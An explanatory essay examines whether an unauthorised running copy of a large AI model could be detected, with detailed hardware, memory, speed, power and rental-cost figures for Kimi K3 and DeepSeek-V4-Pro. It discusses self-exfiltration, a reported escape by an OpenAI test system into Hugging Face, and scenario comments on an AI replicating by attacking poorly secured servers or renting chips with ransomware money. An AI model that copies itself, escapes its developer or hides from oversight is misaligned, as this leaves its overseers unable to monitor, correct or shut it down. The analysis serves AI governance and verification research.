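# How many data centres can run the largest AI models, and whether an unauthorised copy could be found

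## The argument that a copied model would have few places to run

The largest AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on specialised chips, most of which sit in data centres owned by a few large companies. Some people infer that a stolen copy, or a copy that a model had made of itself, would have few places to run, so somebody would find it. Whether they are right matters because the developer could not monitor, correct or switch off a copy outside its control. It also matters for international agreements on AI, because a government that wants to check how another country uses a powerful model must first know where the model is running.

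### Models, chips and data centres

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine what text the model produces from a given input. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are worth stealing because they are the product of everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing power. Running the model requires the file of weights and ordinary software to carry out the arithmetic, but not the training data or the developer's consent.

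Developers produce the weights by training. A program feeds the model text, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to calculate an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Ordinary processors do this arithmetic far too slowly for a large model, so companies use accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each accelerator has a limited amount of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory. The weights must be held there for the model to run quickly, because the chip reads from them again for every token. If a model is too big for one accelerator's memory, its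 operator splits the weights over several accelerators joined by fast links. A server is one machine, typically with eight accelerators, though some newer designs join far more. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, describes an Nvidia cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical cabinet in a data centre that doesn't run AI. A site is a data centre building or a group of neighbouring buildings under one owner or operator.

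The best-known sites are vast because they train models and serve a very large number of users, so their size doesn't show how large a site must be to run a leading model. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle, by Epoch AI's estimate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* bases its count of suitable sites on training. One GPU from a high-end home computer would take about 288 years to train ChatGPT, while the 10,000 GPUs OpenAI reportedly used would take about ten and a half days at perfect efficiency. The article estimates that the United Kingdom may have two or three places with thousands of GPUs ready for AI research, all in data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This estimate is rather old, and it counts places to train a model, which a thief who has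 the weights would not need to do.

The difference in scale is large. Epoch AI puts the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that equals the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. For inference, by contrast, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat "more than 64 cutting-edge chips" as an example of a high requirement. (Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, but wrote in their own names.)

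Inference also depends less than training on fast connections between machines. During training, accelerators must constantly exchange corrections to the weights. The accelerators that share one set of weights for inference still need fast links to one another, but only text has to pass in and out of the group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow outside connection, which could still answer text requests efficiently but could not usefully join a large training run elsewhere.

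The group does not have to be near its users either. A signal from Texas to Tokyo takes about 50 milliseconds, according to Epoch AI's figures, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Someone hiding a copy could therefore put it on a different continent from its users, who would hardly notice the delay.

### Stored copies and running copies

A stored copy is a file of weights on a disk, and anyone who can read the file can duplicate it. A running copy is loaded into the memory of one or more machines and answers requests. Only a running copy needs accelerators, so the argument from scarce hardware applies only to running copies.

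People on both sides tend to blur the difference between storing a model and running it. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum from September 2025, compares an escaped AI to computer viruses such as the Morris worm of 1988 and ILOVEYOU in 2000, which kept spreading no matter what people unplugged. The essay adds that AI models are "just files" that people can store in countless places. That is true, but the viruses did their damage because they could run on the ordinary computers they reached. The weights of a very large model do nothing on an office computer until someone moves them to a machine with enough memory.

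If the authorities shut down a running copy, anyone with a stored backup could start the model again elsewhere, and the authorities would have to restart their search. A shortage of accelerators does not help against a backup. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* excerpts a text in which Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, judged that a model's escape from its developer's servers would probably be impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are so easy to make and so hard to find.

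Writers often use "copy" more loosely, to mean each conversation or task the model is running. One set of weights in memory can serve many of these at once, so a company that runs "a million copies" in this sense has loaded the weights far fewer than a million times.

### Three kinds of unauthorised copy

An unauthorised copy is any copy, stored or running, that the developer has not permitted. A running copy can arise in three ways, and scarce hardware affects each differently.

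Most people think of an unauthorised copy as a stolen one running on outside machines. The thief may be a foreign state, a criminal group, an employee, or the model itself (researchers call this self-exfiltration). Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* describes the motives. A thief could strip out the model's safety training and use it for surveillance or weapons development, or sell the weights to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, though Banerjee doubts they would be worth much if freely available models were only a few months behind. A state that stole an unreleased model could use it in its own AI research.

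An internal copy is one that an employee, an intruder or an AI agent runs on the developer's own machines without permission. The weights and accelerators are already there, so the shortage of accelerators elsewhere makes no difference. Whether anyone notices the copy depends on how well the developer keeps track of its own computers.

A licensed host could also run unauthorised copies. Developers often let cloud companies keep the weights on their servers and sell access to the model. Such a company could run more copies than its contract allows, or run them for customers the developer has not approved. An outside observer would struggle to tell these excess copies from the permitted ones, because the hardware is in a known place and is meant to run this model.

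An AI system can misbehave badly without producing an unauthorised copy of itself. In July 2026, a system that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as this one did, and a true "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. *But have the weights left the server*, a post from the same month, still called on OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy was running on someone else's computer, though it conceded that this did not seem all that likely to have happened.

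One commenter explained that a company's AI agents usually depend on three separate computers: an inference server that holds the weights, a second machine that keeps track of the agent's task and passes messages, and a third on which the agent runs its code. Escaping from the third does not by itself give an agent access to the weights on the first. This makes theft less likely, but the commenter was describing usual practice, and the post was a request for evidence about a particular case.

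### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The largest models need hardware that few sites have.
2. Those sites are known, and their owners control who uses them.
3. Someone can tell what the chips at those sites are running.
4. So someone would find an unauthorised running copy.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If premise 1 is false, the search has to cover a great many small machines. If premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false, the copy may be at a site that nobody has listed, or on chips that someone has rented under a false name. If only premise 3 is false, investigators have a complete list of places to look but no way of telling which of them holds the copy. For an internal copy or an excess copy, premises 1 and 2 are almost trivially true, so whether the conclusion holds depends on premise 3.

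Premise 2 contains two claims, and one has stronger evidence than the other. The largest sites are hard to hide because, as Epoch AI points out, their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. But Epoch AI also acknowledges that once a data centre is built, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computers inside, and satellite pictures of the cooling equipment don't show this. The owner may know more, though an owner who rents out chips knows the name on the account and not necessarily what the customer does with the chips.

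Even if investigators find a copy, they may be unable to stop it. Leike writes that a developer could contact the owners or administrators of the server running the model, but they may be unresponsive or uncooperative. A government that had ordered the theft would not cooperate. The conclusion also includes no time limit for finding a copy, and one that investigators find after six months may already have done what the thief wanted.

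### Who relies on the argument and who doubts it

Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the GPUs to compete with OpenAI on price. Selling access would also expose the theft if the developer had trained the model to react to a secret phrase, since the developer could identify the model by typing that phrase into the public service. Neither point applies to a thief who runs one copy in private, which takes far less hardware and gives the developer no public service to test.

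Scher and Thiergart also rely on a model running in few locations, but they would use security to keep the number small rather than assume that the world's hardware limits it. They reason that inspectors must know of every running copy before they can monitor how people use a model, and that the most promising way to achieve this is to secure the weights so well that they never leave a small number of monitored places. They also consider restricting chips everywhere, but expect this to be very difficult even if a model needs more than 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible if it can run on consumer hardware. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. They therefore do not rely on premises 1 and 2, although they have good reason to want both to be true.

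Others reject the argument outright. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that an AI smarter than people would hide its intentions until it had escaped. By the time its operators noticed, it might be in a rogue state's data centre, or have worked out how to run much smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. The rogue state is a problem for premise 2, because the data centre's owner would be on the copy's side. Smaller copies would make premise 1 false, but only if the AI could shrink itself without losing the abilities that made it dangerous, which the page assumes but does not show.

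The most direct exchange is about *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of increasingly capable models. By January 2027 one model, Agent-2, can escape, survive and replicate on its own. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a mostly friendly critique, objects that Agent-2 sounds so expensive to run that it could copy itself to only a few servers, whose administrators would surely notice.

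In the comments, one person tries to put a number on "a few". The commenter recalls that OpenBrain could run something like a million copies of Agent-2 in parallel with only about 15% of the world's AI computing power. All the world's AI chips could then run six to seven million copies, so one copy would need roughly a ten-millionth of them, by the commenter's rounding. Personal computers would be too small, but probably "a lot" of servers would be big enough, including some academic clusters and hobby projects. Agent-2 could attack all of them and accept that some owners would catch it, or attack only the least secure 0.1% and hope that nobody would. Another suggestion in the thread is that it could rent chips with money from ransomware, which would not require breaking into the host.

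The ten-millionth figure is an average, but a lone copy needs a machine big enough to hold the whole model. Suppose one server holds the weights and works on 100 tasks at once. Those tasks could loosely be called 100 copies, each using 1% of a server, but nobody can run the model on 1% of a server, because the weights would not fit. If a million parallel copies means a million tasks, the smallest machine that could run Agent-2 may be much bigger than the reply suggests. Even if it were 100 times bigger, the world's chips would have room for tens of thousands of separate running copies, far more than "a few".

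Still, the critique was about whether administrators would notice, which depends on how many sites and owners the machines are spread across. Tens of thousands of suitable machines might be at thousands of sites or at a hundred, with many owners or very few, and the reply's count of chips doesn't show which. Neither side states how much memory Agent-2's weights would fill, and the size of the smallest suitable machine depends on that.

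## The hardware one running copy needs

The smallest machine that can run a model is roughly the smallest one with enough fast memory to hold its weights. Two Chinese companies have published the weights of very large models, so anyone can measure the files and test which machines run them, which isn't possible for a fictional model such as Agent-2. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and DeepSeek released the final version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in August. Each runs on a single server with eight accelerators.

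### The memory rule

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. So for the weights alone:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per parameter, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits.

The machine also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the text. The model uses these results to write each new token, and recalculating them every time would waste a lot of computation. The cache grows with the length of the text, and each text the model is processing at the same time needs its own cache.

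*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical paper on the model, uses a common design as its baseline, in which each layer stores 2,048 16-bit numbers, or 4,096 bytes, per token. A text of a million tokens would then take about 4.3 GB per layer, or about 400 GB in a model with 93 layers, the number in Kimi K3. Developers have learned to make this cache much smaller. DeepSeek merges the entries of several neighbouring tokens and stores most of the numbers in 8 bits, and it reports that its cache for a million tokens is only about 2% of the baseline size.

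The rest is overhead, such as working space for the calculations and buffers for messages between accelerators. Many companies run models with vLLM, which is free software. Its instructions for running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, titled *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, let the software use 90 or 95% of each accelerator's memory and leave the remainder as a margin.

### Why every expert has to be in memory

Both models are mixtures of experts. In most layers, the bulk of the parameters sit in many separate blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 92 such layers with 896 experts each, and the router picks 16 in each layer. Another two experts per layer process every token. K3 therefore uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, less than 4%, for any one token.

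The machine needs room for more than the 104 billion, because the router chooses experts again for every token in every layer, and the software can't determine the choice until the calculation reaches that layer. The chip maker AMD (2026), in its detailed guide to running K3 on its accelerators, gives this as the reason all the experts must stay in memory. If the router chose at random, a 200-token text would use 97% of the experts in a layer. Real choices are less even, but a long task will still use a large share of them.

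The mixture-of-experts design reduces arithmetic and reading from memory, which makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but it doesn't reduce the amount of memory the model needs. An operator can keep the experts in slower memory and read them from there, but the model then runs much more slowly.

### What quantisation saves and costs

Quantisation shrinks the weights by rounding each parameter to one of a small number of values. Four bits allow only 16 values, so a group of neighbouring parameters usually shares a scaling factor that fits those values to the group's range. K3's experts use MXFP4, a format of this kind in which 32 parameters share one 8-bit factor, so each parameter takes 4.25 bits in total.

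Halving the bits halves the memory and can nearly double the speed, because the chips have half as much to read, but it also introduces errors. Heavy compression can make reasoning models less accurate because they go over a problem many times, according to a report on an earlier Moonshot model by the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025). Moonshot addressed this with quantisation-aware training, which imitates the rounding during the last stages of training so that the model learns to work with rounded weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* calls the resulting savings "lossless", though this is the developer's assessment of its own model. Moonshot used the same method for K3.

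Someone who has only the finished weights can round them further, probably without needing the data or computing power for more training. QuantTrio, a group that publishes compressed versions of other developers' models, did this without training data in *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*. By the memory rule, K3's weights take about 875 GB at 2.5 bits, and QuantTrio confirmed that its version runs on eight Nvidia H200s, which could not hold the original. The group's measure of loss rises from 0.043 at four bits to 0.18 at three and 0.45 at two. The share of parameters too large for the format, which have to be cut down, rises from 0.6% at four bits to 12% at two. These numbers suggest that the damage grows quickly below four bits, though they don't measure how many more tasks the model would fail.

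### Kimi K3

The reference page for the model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 2.8 trillion parameters and 4-bit weights. Under the memory rule, the weights would take 1,400 GB. AMD puts the actual file at about 1,561 GB, and the cloud company Hyperstack measured the same size when it downloaded the weights.

The published dimensions of the model account for the difference. Each expert that the router can pick consists of three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters. There are 896 of these experts in each of 92 layers, which makes 2.72 trillion parameters. At 4.25 bits each, they fill 1,446 GB, the same figure AMD gives in its breakdown of the file. The other parameters, about 57 billion, include the attention layers and the experts that work on every token. They take 16 bits each and add 114 GB, which brings the average across the file to about 4.5 bits per parameter.

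Nvidia's B200 accelerator has 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,536 GB. As the cloud company Spheron points out, that is 25 GB too little for the weights alone. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) therefore gives 16 B200s as the minimum. The newer B300 has 288 GB, so eight of them have 2,304 GB, which leaves about 743 GB free after the weights are loaded. The reference page lists the Dell XE9780, a server with B300s, as compatible, so the necessary hardware is a standard product from an ordinary computer maker.

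AMD worked out how the model fits on eight of its own MI355X accelerators, which have slightly more memory than the B300. The software cuts every expert into eight slices and puts one on each accelerator. Some smaller parts are copied in full to all eight, so each accelerator holds 205 GB of weights rather than the 195 GB that an equal division would give. A text of a million tokens would add about 15.5 GB to each, mostly KV cache, which is small because only 24 of K3's 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Weights and text together would take up 71% of the memory. AMD then ran the model on this machine to answer 1,319 school mathematics problems, with texts of up to about 16,000 tokens, so the fit has been tested at that length but only calculated for a million tokens.

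vLLM's developers write that K3 "can barely fit" in one of Nvidia's eight-B300 servers, and their hardware notes, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, recommend several servers for production traffic. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators. A person who wants one private copy can ignore this advice, because it is about serving many users efficiently, and those users' KV caches alone would soon fill the free 743 GB.

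Older accelerators can also run K3 if there are enough of them. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a machine-readable version of the instructions, lists a tested set-up with two servers of H200s. Hyperstack used 32 H100s in four servers. The H100 is an earlier chip of the same generation as the H200, with only 80 GB of memory, and vLLM does not list it among the hardware it has tested with K3.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

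DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Its expert parameters take 4 bits each, and most of the others take 8. If every parameter took 4 bits, the file would be 800 GB, so the true size should be somewhat larger.

Published sizes range from 832 to 960, partly because they describe different versions and use different units. The preview version is about 865 GB. The August release is about 893 GB because DeepSeek added a small helper model that speeds up text generation. Nvidia's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists 832 because it uses gibibytes, which are about 7% larger than gigabytes. This converts to the same 893 GB. vLLM's instructions mention a file of about 960 GB, which matches neither version, and give no source for the figure. Even the largest figure fits on one server with eight H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each and 1,128 GB in total.

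The maximum text length the server can then handle depends a good deal on the software. In *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, its instructions for the preview version, Nvidia limits eight H200s to 86,016 tokens for lack of memory. vLLM allows 800,000 on the same hardware, and Nvidia's instructions for the August release allow the full 1,048,576, with space in the cache for about three texts of that length. An early report that a model barely fits on a machine may therefore be out of date a few months later.

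Starting a copy is quick compared with most searches. Nvidia estimates one and a half to three hours to download the preview weights, and 15 to 20 minutes to load the August release onto H200s for the first time. Someone who loses one server but has a backup of the weights on another could be running the model again within an hour.

| Model | Weights | Accelerators for one copy | Servers | Their total memory |
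|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 8 B300 | 1 | 2,304 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 16 B200 | 2 | 3,072 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 16 H200 | 2 | 2,256 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 32 H100 | 4 | 2,560 GB |
| Kimi K3, cut to 2.5 bits | about 875 GB | 8 H200 | 1 | 1,128 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August release | 893 GB | 8 H200 | 1 | 1,128 GB |

### How fast one copy can write

To write a token, the accelerators must read every active parameter from memory. When they are working on only one text, they usually finish the arithmetic sooner than the memory can deliver the numbers, so the memory sets the limit:

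highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. Going by AMD's breakdown, K3 reads about 137 GB per token, made up of about 26 GB for the 16 experts chosen in each layer and about 111 GB for the parts that every token uses. Multiplying the 104 billion active parameters by the average of 4.5 bits gives only 58 GB, which is too low because the parameters that every token uses are mostly 16-bit.

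Each MI355X can read 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) a second at its peak, so eight can read 64 terabytes. Dividing by 137 GB gives a ceiling of about 470 tokens a second. Real systems stay well below this ceiling. vLLM's developers measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 accelerators, twice as many chips as the calculation assumes. Between layers, the memory is partly idle while the accelerators exchange results and start new calculations.

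They reached 370 tokens a second with speculative decoding, in which a small helper model predicts the next few tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass, so one round of reading can yield several tokens. In their tests, K3 produced about 4.7 tokens per pass when writing code and 2.6 in creative writing, where the next word is harder to predict. The ceiling of 470 tokens a second assumes one token per pass, so speculative decoding could exceed it if the predictions are good.

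DeepSeek-V4-Pro has less data to read from memory for each token. Its 49 billion active parameters take up 25 to 49 GB, depending on how many are 8-bit, so the same eight accelerators would have a ceiling of at least 1,300 tokens a second. Nvidia reports about 52 tokens a second for each user on eight H200s, which are slower chips, in a test with long inputs and a few users at once. That is still about ten times as fast as most people read.

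### Running a model from ordinary memory

The weights can also be held in ordinary memory, the kind in every office computer, and a large server can hold enough of it for K3. A copy might therefore run without any of the scarce accelerators, but ordinary memory has lower bandwidth than accelerator memory.

A Hugging Face user proposed running K3 on a second-hand server with two processors and 1,536 GB of ordinary memory, costing $6,000 to $9,000 in total. The server can read 300 to 340 GB a second from memory, about a two-hundredth of what eight MI355Xs can read. It must read 137 GB for each token, so it could write at most about 2.3 tokens a second.

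The author predicted 3 to 6, but had not built the machine. The author counted only 25 GB per token, which is about right for the chosen experts, and put the rest of the model on two old GPUs with 64 GB of memory between them. By AMD's figures, the rest takes 114 GB, so it would fit on those GPUs only after further quantisation. Other participants objected that the price was far too low. One put the memory alone at about $50,000 for the current type, and the price another had seen for the older type works out at about $22,000.

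One participant in the discussion reported running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a server with two Intel processors. The model is a smaller relative of V4-Pro with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and it had been cut down to 2 bits per parameter. Without a GPU, the server read input at about 50 tokens a second and wrote at about 15. With two gaming GPUs, it wrote at more than 30. K3 is ten times as large. It has eight times as many active parameters and stores them in at least twice as many bits, so a rough estimate is that a similar machine with enough memory might run K3 at about one token of output a second.

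One token a second is about 65,000 words a day, but that is slow for models that write out long workings before they answer. vLLM's instructions for DeepSeek-V4-Pro recommend allowing up to 384,000 tokens for the hardest problems. An output of that length would take more than four days at one token a second and less than an hour at 118. Reading is slow as well. At 50 tokens a second, a machine would need over half an hour to read 100,000 tokens of code before it wrote anything.

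A copy of this kind could answer occasional questions for a patient owner. It would struggle to break into computers, which requires reacting to what it finds, or to do research at a useful pace. So the first premise of the argument from scarce hardware holds better when the copy has to work quickly.

### Power, cooling and price

The 72-GPU cabinet that Epoch AI describes draws about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the processors and network equipment. Eight GPUs at that rate draw about 11 kilowatts, so one copy of K3 needs roughly as much electricity as one ordinary cabinet without AI chips, perhaps somewhat more if the server has many fans of its own.

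Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, about as much as four or five electric ovens give off. That would make an office too hot to work in, but a server room with space for one more ordinary cabinet can already remove about that much. A single copy therefore does not need the big outdoor cooling plant that makes the largest sites visible in satellite images.

The cheapest way to get the hardware for a short time is to rent it. Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for the 32 H100s that run K3, which is about $1,500 a day or $560,000 a year. The purchase price is less certain. The discussion on Hugging Face starts from the common assumption that enough GPUs for K3 cost "$100k+", which is a loose lower limit, not a seller's price. Either way, the hardware costs far less than the $100 million or more that Banerjee thought a government might pay for stolen weights, and a criminal group that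 lives off ransomware could afford it.

### If the leading closed models are larger

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the number of parameters in their leading models, whose weights a thief would most want. Moonshot says its K3 model is weaker overall than two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models may be larger than K3, but their better results don't prove it.

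A model can perform about as well as a much larger one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on a model from September, reports that a version with 552 billion parameters performs on a par with V4-Pro, which has nearly three times as many. The comparison uses DeepSeek's own tests and covers the base models, before the training that turns them into assistants. If the new model uses as many bits per parameter as V4-Pro, its weights take up about 300 GB and would fit on two B200s.

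For the opposite case, suppose that a closed model has 14 trillion parameters, five times as many as K3, also stored at 4.5 bits each. This is an assumption, not an estimate of any real model. The weights would fill about 7.8 terabytes, so holding them would take at least 28 accelerators with 288 GB each. Four servers with eight accelerators each, joined by fast links, would hold the weights, leave 1.4 terabytes for caches and overhead, and draw about 45 kilowatts. A single cabinet of 72 such accelerators has more than 20 terabytes of memory and could hold two copies.

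Ordinary memory would hardly be practical any more. No single server the size of the one in the Hugging Face proposal could hold the weights, and if the active parameters also grew fivefold, a machine like that could generate at most one token every two seconds. Rounding the weights to 2.5 bits each would shrink the model to about 4.4 terabytes. Two B300 servers could hold that with very little memory to spare, though the rounding might make the model less accurate.

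A model five times larger than K3 needs four servers instead of one, and they still fit in one room. Scher and Thiergart gave more than 64 leading chips as an example of a high requirement. With 288 GB of memory on each chip, 64 chips can hold the weights of a model with up to about 33 trillion parameters, nearly twelve times the size of K3.

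## The hardware that many copies need

One copy of Kimi K3 can process dozens of texts at once on a single server, or thousands when its weights are spread over a large group of chips. How much work an operator gets from a model therefore depends on the number of chips and the links between them, and only loosely on the number of copies.

### Batching

When K3 writes a single text, it reads about 137 GB of weights for each token, and the accelerators spend most of their time waiting for memory. They can use that time to work on many texts at once, which engineers call batching. In each pass, every text gets one new token, and the accelerators read each weight once and apply it to all the texts that need it.

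In a mixture of experts, different texts need different experts, which reduces the saving at first. If the router chose at random, 64 tokens would use about 68% of the experts in each layer, and the machine would read about 1,100 GB per pass. That is eight times as much as for one text, but the pass produces 64 tokens, so the reading per token falls from 137 GB to about 17 GB. With 500 texts, nearly every expert is in use and each pass reads the whole file, which works out to about 3 GB per token. Adding more texts after that does not increase the amount of weights read per pass.

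They do add arithmetic, and eventually the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives figures for Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72 rack that show roughly where this happens. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so it can read all of K3's weights in 2.7 milliseconds. It can also do 360 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 970 trillion in those 2.7 milliseconds. Each token takes about 208 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each of the 104 billion active parameters. The rack can therefore process about 4,700 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once. Each text needs one token per reading, so memory sets the limit until the rack is working on about 4,700 texts at once, and calculation sets it after that. The estimate leaves out the time spent reading the KV caches and the delays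 between chips.

A server with eight chips of the same type has the same ratio of calculating speed to memory bandwidth, so it needs just as many texts to reach that point, but it doesn't have enough memory for them. The instructions for Moonshot AI's K3 in SGLang, a free program for running models, give a limit of 60 to 101 texts at a time on eight B300s, depending on the settings. K3 reserves a block of working memory for each text, and those blocks run out first. An operator can fit in several times more texts by switching off the feature that saves earlier texts for reuse, but a single server still leaves most of its calculating power idle while generating text.

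Batching also makes each user wait longer, since a pass with more texts takes more time. *InferenceX Articles*, a collection from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures AI hardware, gives an example in which each user's speed rises about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second. This cuts the total output of each chip by a factor of about 30, from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The owner of a single private copy has the same choice between a few fast agents and many slow ones.

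### Reading prompts and writing answers

The software has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process thousands of tokens in one pass, and even a single long prompt can keep the chips busy with arithmetic. It writes the answer one token per pass, so writing depends mainly on memory. If the same chips do both jobs, one user's long prompt delays everyone else's answers.

Large operators therefore divide their chips into two pools. The first pool processes prompts and builds the KV cache, then sends the cache over a fast link to the second pool, which generates the answers. Umans, a small provider, describes in *Kimi K3 from day zero* how it came to serve K3 this way, and notes that Moonshot does the same in its own service. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek all use separate pools for their public services.

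A small operator can do without the second pool. SGLang's instructions include a set-up in which one server with eight B300s does both reading and writing.

### Why large operators prefer racks of 72 chips

Large operators also spread the experts of one copy over more chips than are needed to hold the weights. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* explains why using K3's predecessor, which has 384 experts in each layer. Spreading them over 16 chips instead of four cuts the number on each chip from 96 to 24. Each chip then has less to keep reading from memory and more memory free for texts, and each expert can receive tokens from more users per pass, so the chips spend more of their time calculating.

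Spreading a model's experts over many chips creates traffic between them. In every layer, each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. For a model with 60 such layers, this makes about 120 exchanges per pass. In an ordinary server, only eight chips share the fastest links. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports that a chip can send 900 GB a second to its neighbours over these links, but only 50 GB a second to a chip in another server. When experts are spread over several servers, chips therefore sit idle until data arrives from the others. In Nvidia's racks, all 72 chips share the fast links, and Google Cloud recommends these racks to its customers for K3.

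How much a rack gains depends on the speed each user wants. SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model with 671 billion parameters, on GB200 racks and on B200 servers, which have chips of the same generation. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* gives the figures for K3, measured in August 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a different test, which replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) lists the test's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

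| Model and measure | Racks of 72 | Servers of 8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, tokens per second per chip at 25 per user | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek R1, the same at 125 per user | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| DeepSeek R1, the same at 275 per user | 103 | 126 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K3 at 50 per user, GB200 against B200 | 4,579 | 3,976 | 1.15 |
| Kimi K3 at 50 per user, GB300 against B300 | 8,047 | 6,083 | 1.32 |
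| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents per megawatt, GB300 against B300 | 61,354 | 21,053 | 2.9 |

(The token figures count reading and writing together.)

The racks' advantage over ordinary servers is largest at medium speeds. When users accept slow answers, the servers can gather large batches and perform nearly as well. At the highest speeds, each batch contains so few texts that spreading the experts brings no benefit. SemiAnalysis also estimates that a chip-hour costs 13% more in a GB200 rack than in a B200 server, which cancels most of a 15% gain. A company that sells answers to millions of people has good reason to pay for racks, because even a modest saving on each token adds up. Someone with a few unauthorised copies could use ordinary servers and lose some efficiency.

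The age of the chips can matter much more than the rack. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, H200s process only 70 tokens a second per chip and handle about one text at a time, while a GB300 rack processes 43 to 169 times as many tokens per chip. So a group of H200s can hold K3 but processes very little text with it. This gap may narrow, since SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes it partly to a lack of software written for K3 on these older chips.

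### DeepSeek's service in early 2025

Benchmarks test one machine or one group of machines at a time. The best-documented example of a whole public service is the one DeepSeek ran for its models V3 and R1. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (DeepSeek AI Insights, 2025) reproduces DeepSeek's own account of the service over 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. The service used 227 servers on average and 278 at its peak. Each server had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips, so the service ran on 2,224 chips at its peak. At night DeepSeek moved some of the servers to research and training.

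In those 24 hours, the service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. For 56% of the input, the results of earlier processing were already on disk, so the chips did not have to repeat it. DeepSeek processed prompts on groups of four servers, or 32 chips, and generated answers on groups of 18 servers, or 144 chips. In the larger groups, each chip held two of the experts that the router can pick in each layer.

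If each group of servers held one set of weights, only about 31 running copies, divided between two models, served all of DeepSeek's users. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, the company's list of its published software and results, gives the speed of one server as 73,700 tokens a second when reading and 14,800 when writing. At these speeds, the day's work needs about 96 servers for reading and 131 for writing, matching the reported average of 227. These servers make up roughly 24 reading groups and seven writing groups. Each user got about 20 to 22 tokens a second, so the service was writing about 90,000 answers at any moment.

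An outside team with published software and about a hundred chips could soon come close to the efficiency of a large service. In May 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* reported 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per server, on 12 rented servers with 96 H100s in total. The conditions differed from DeepSeek's, so the figures don't show which system was better.

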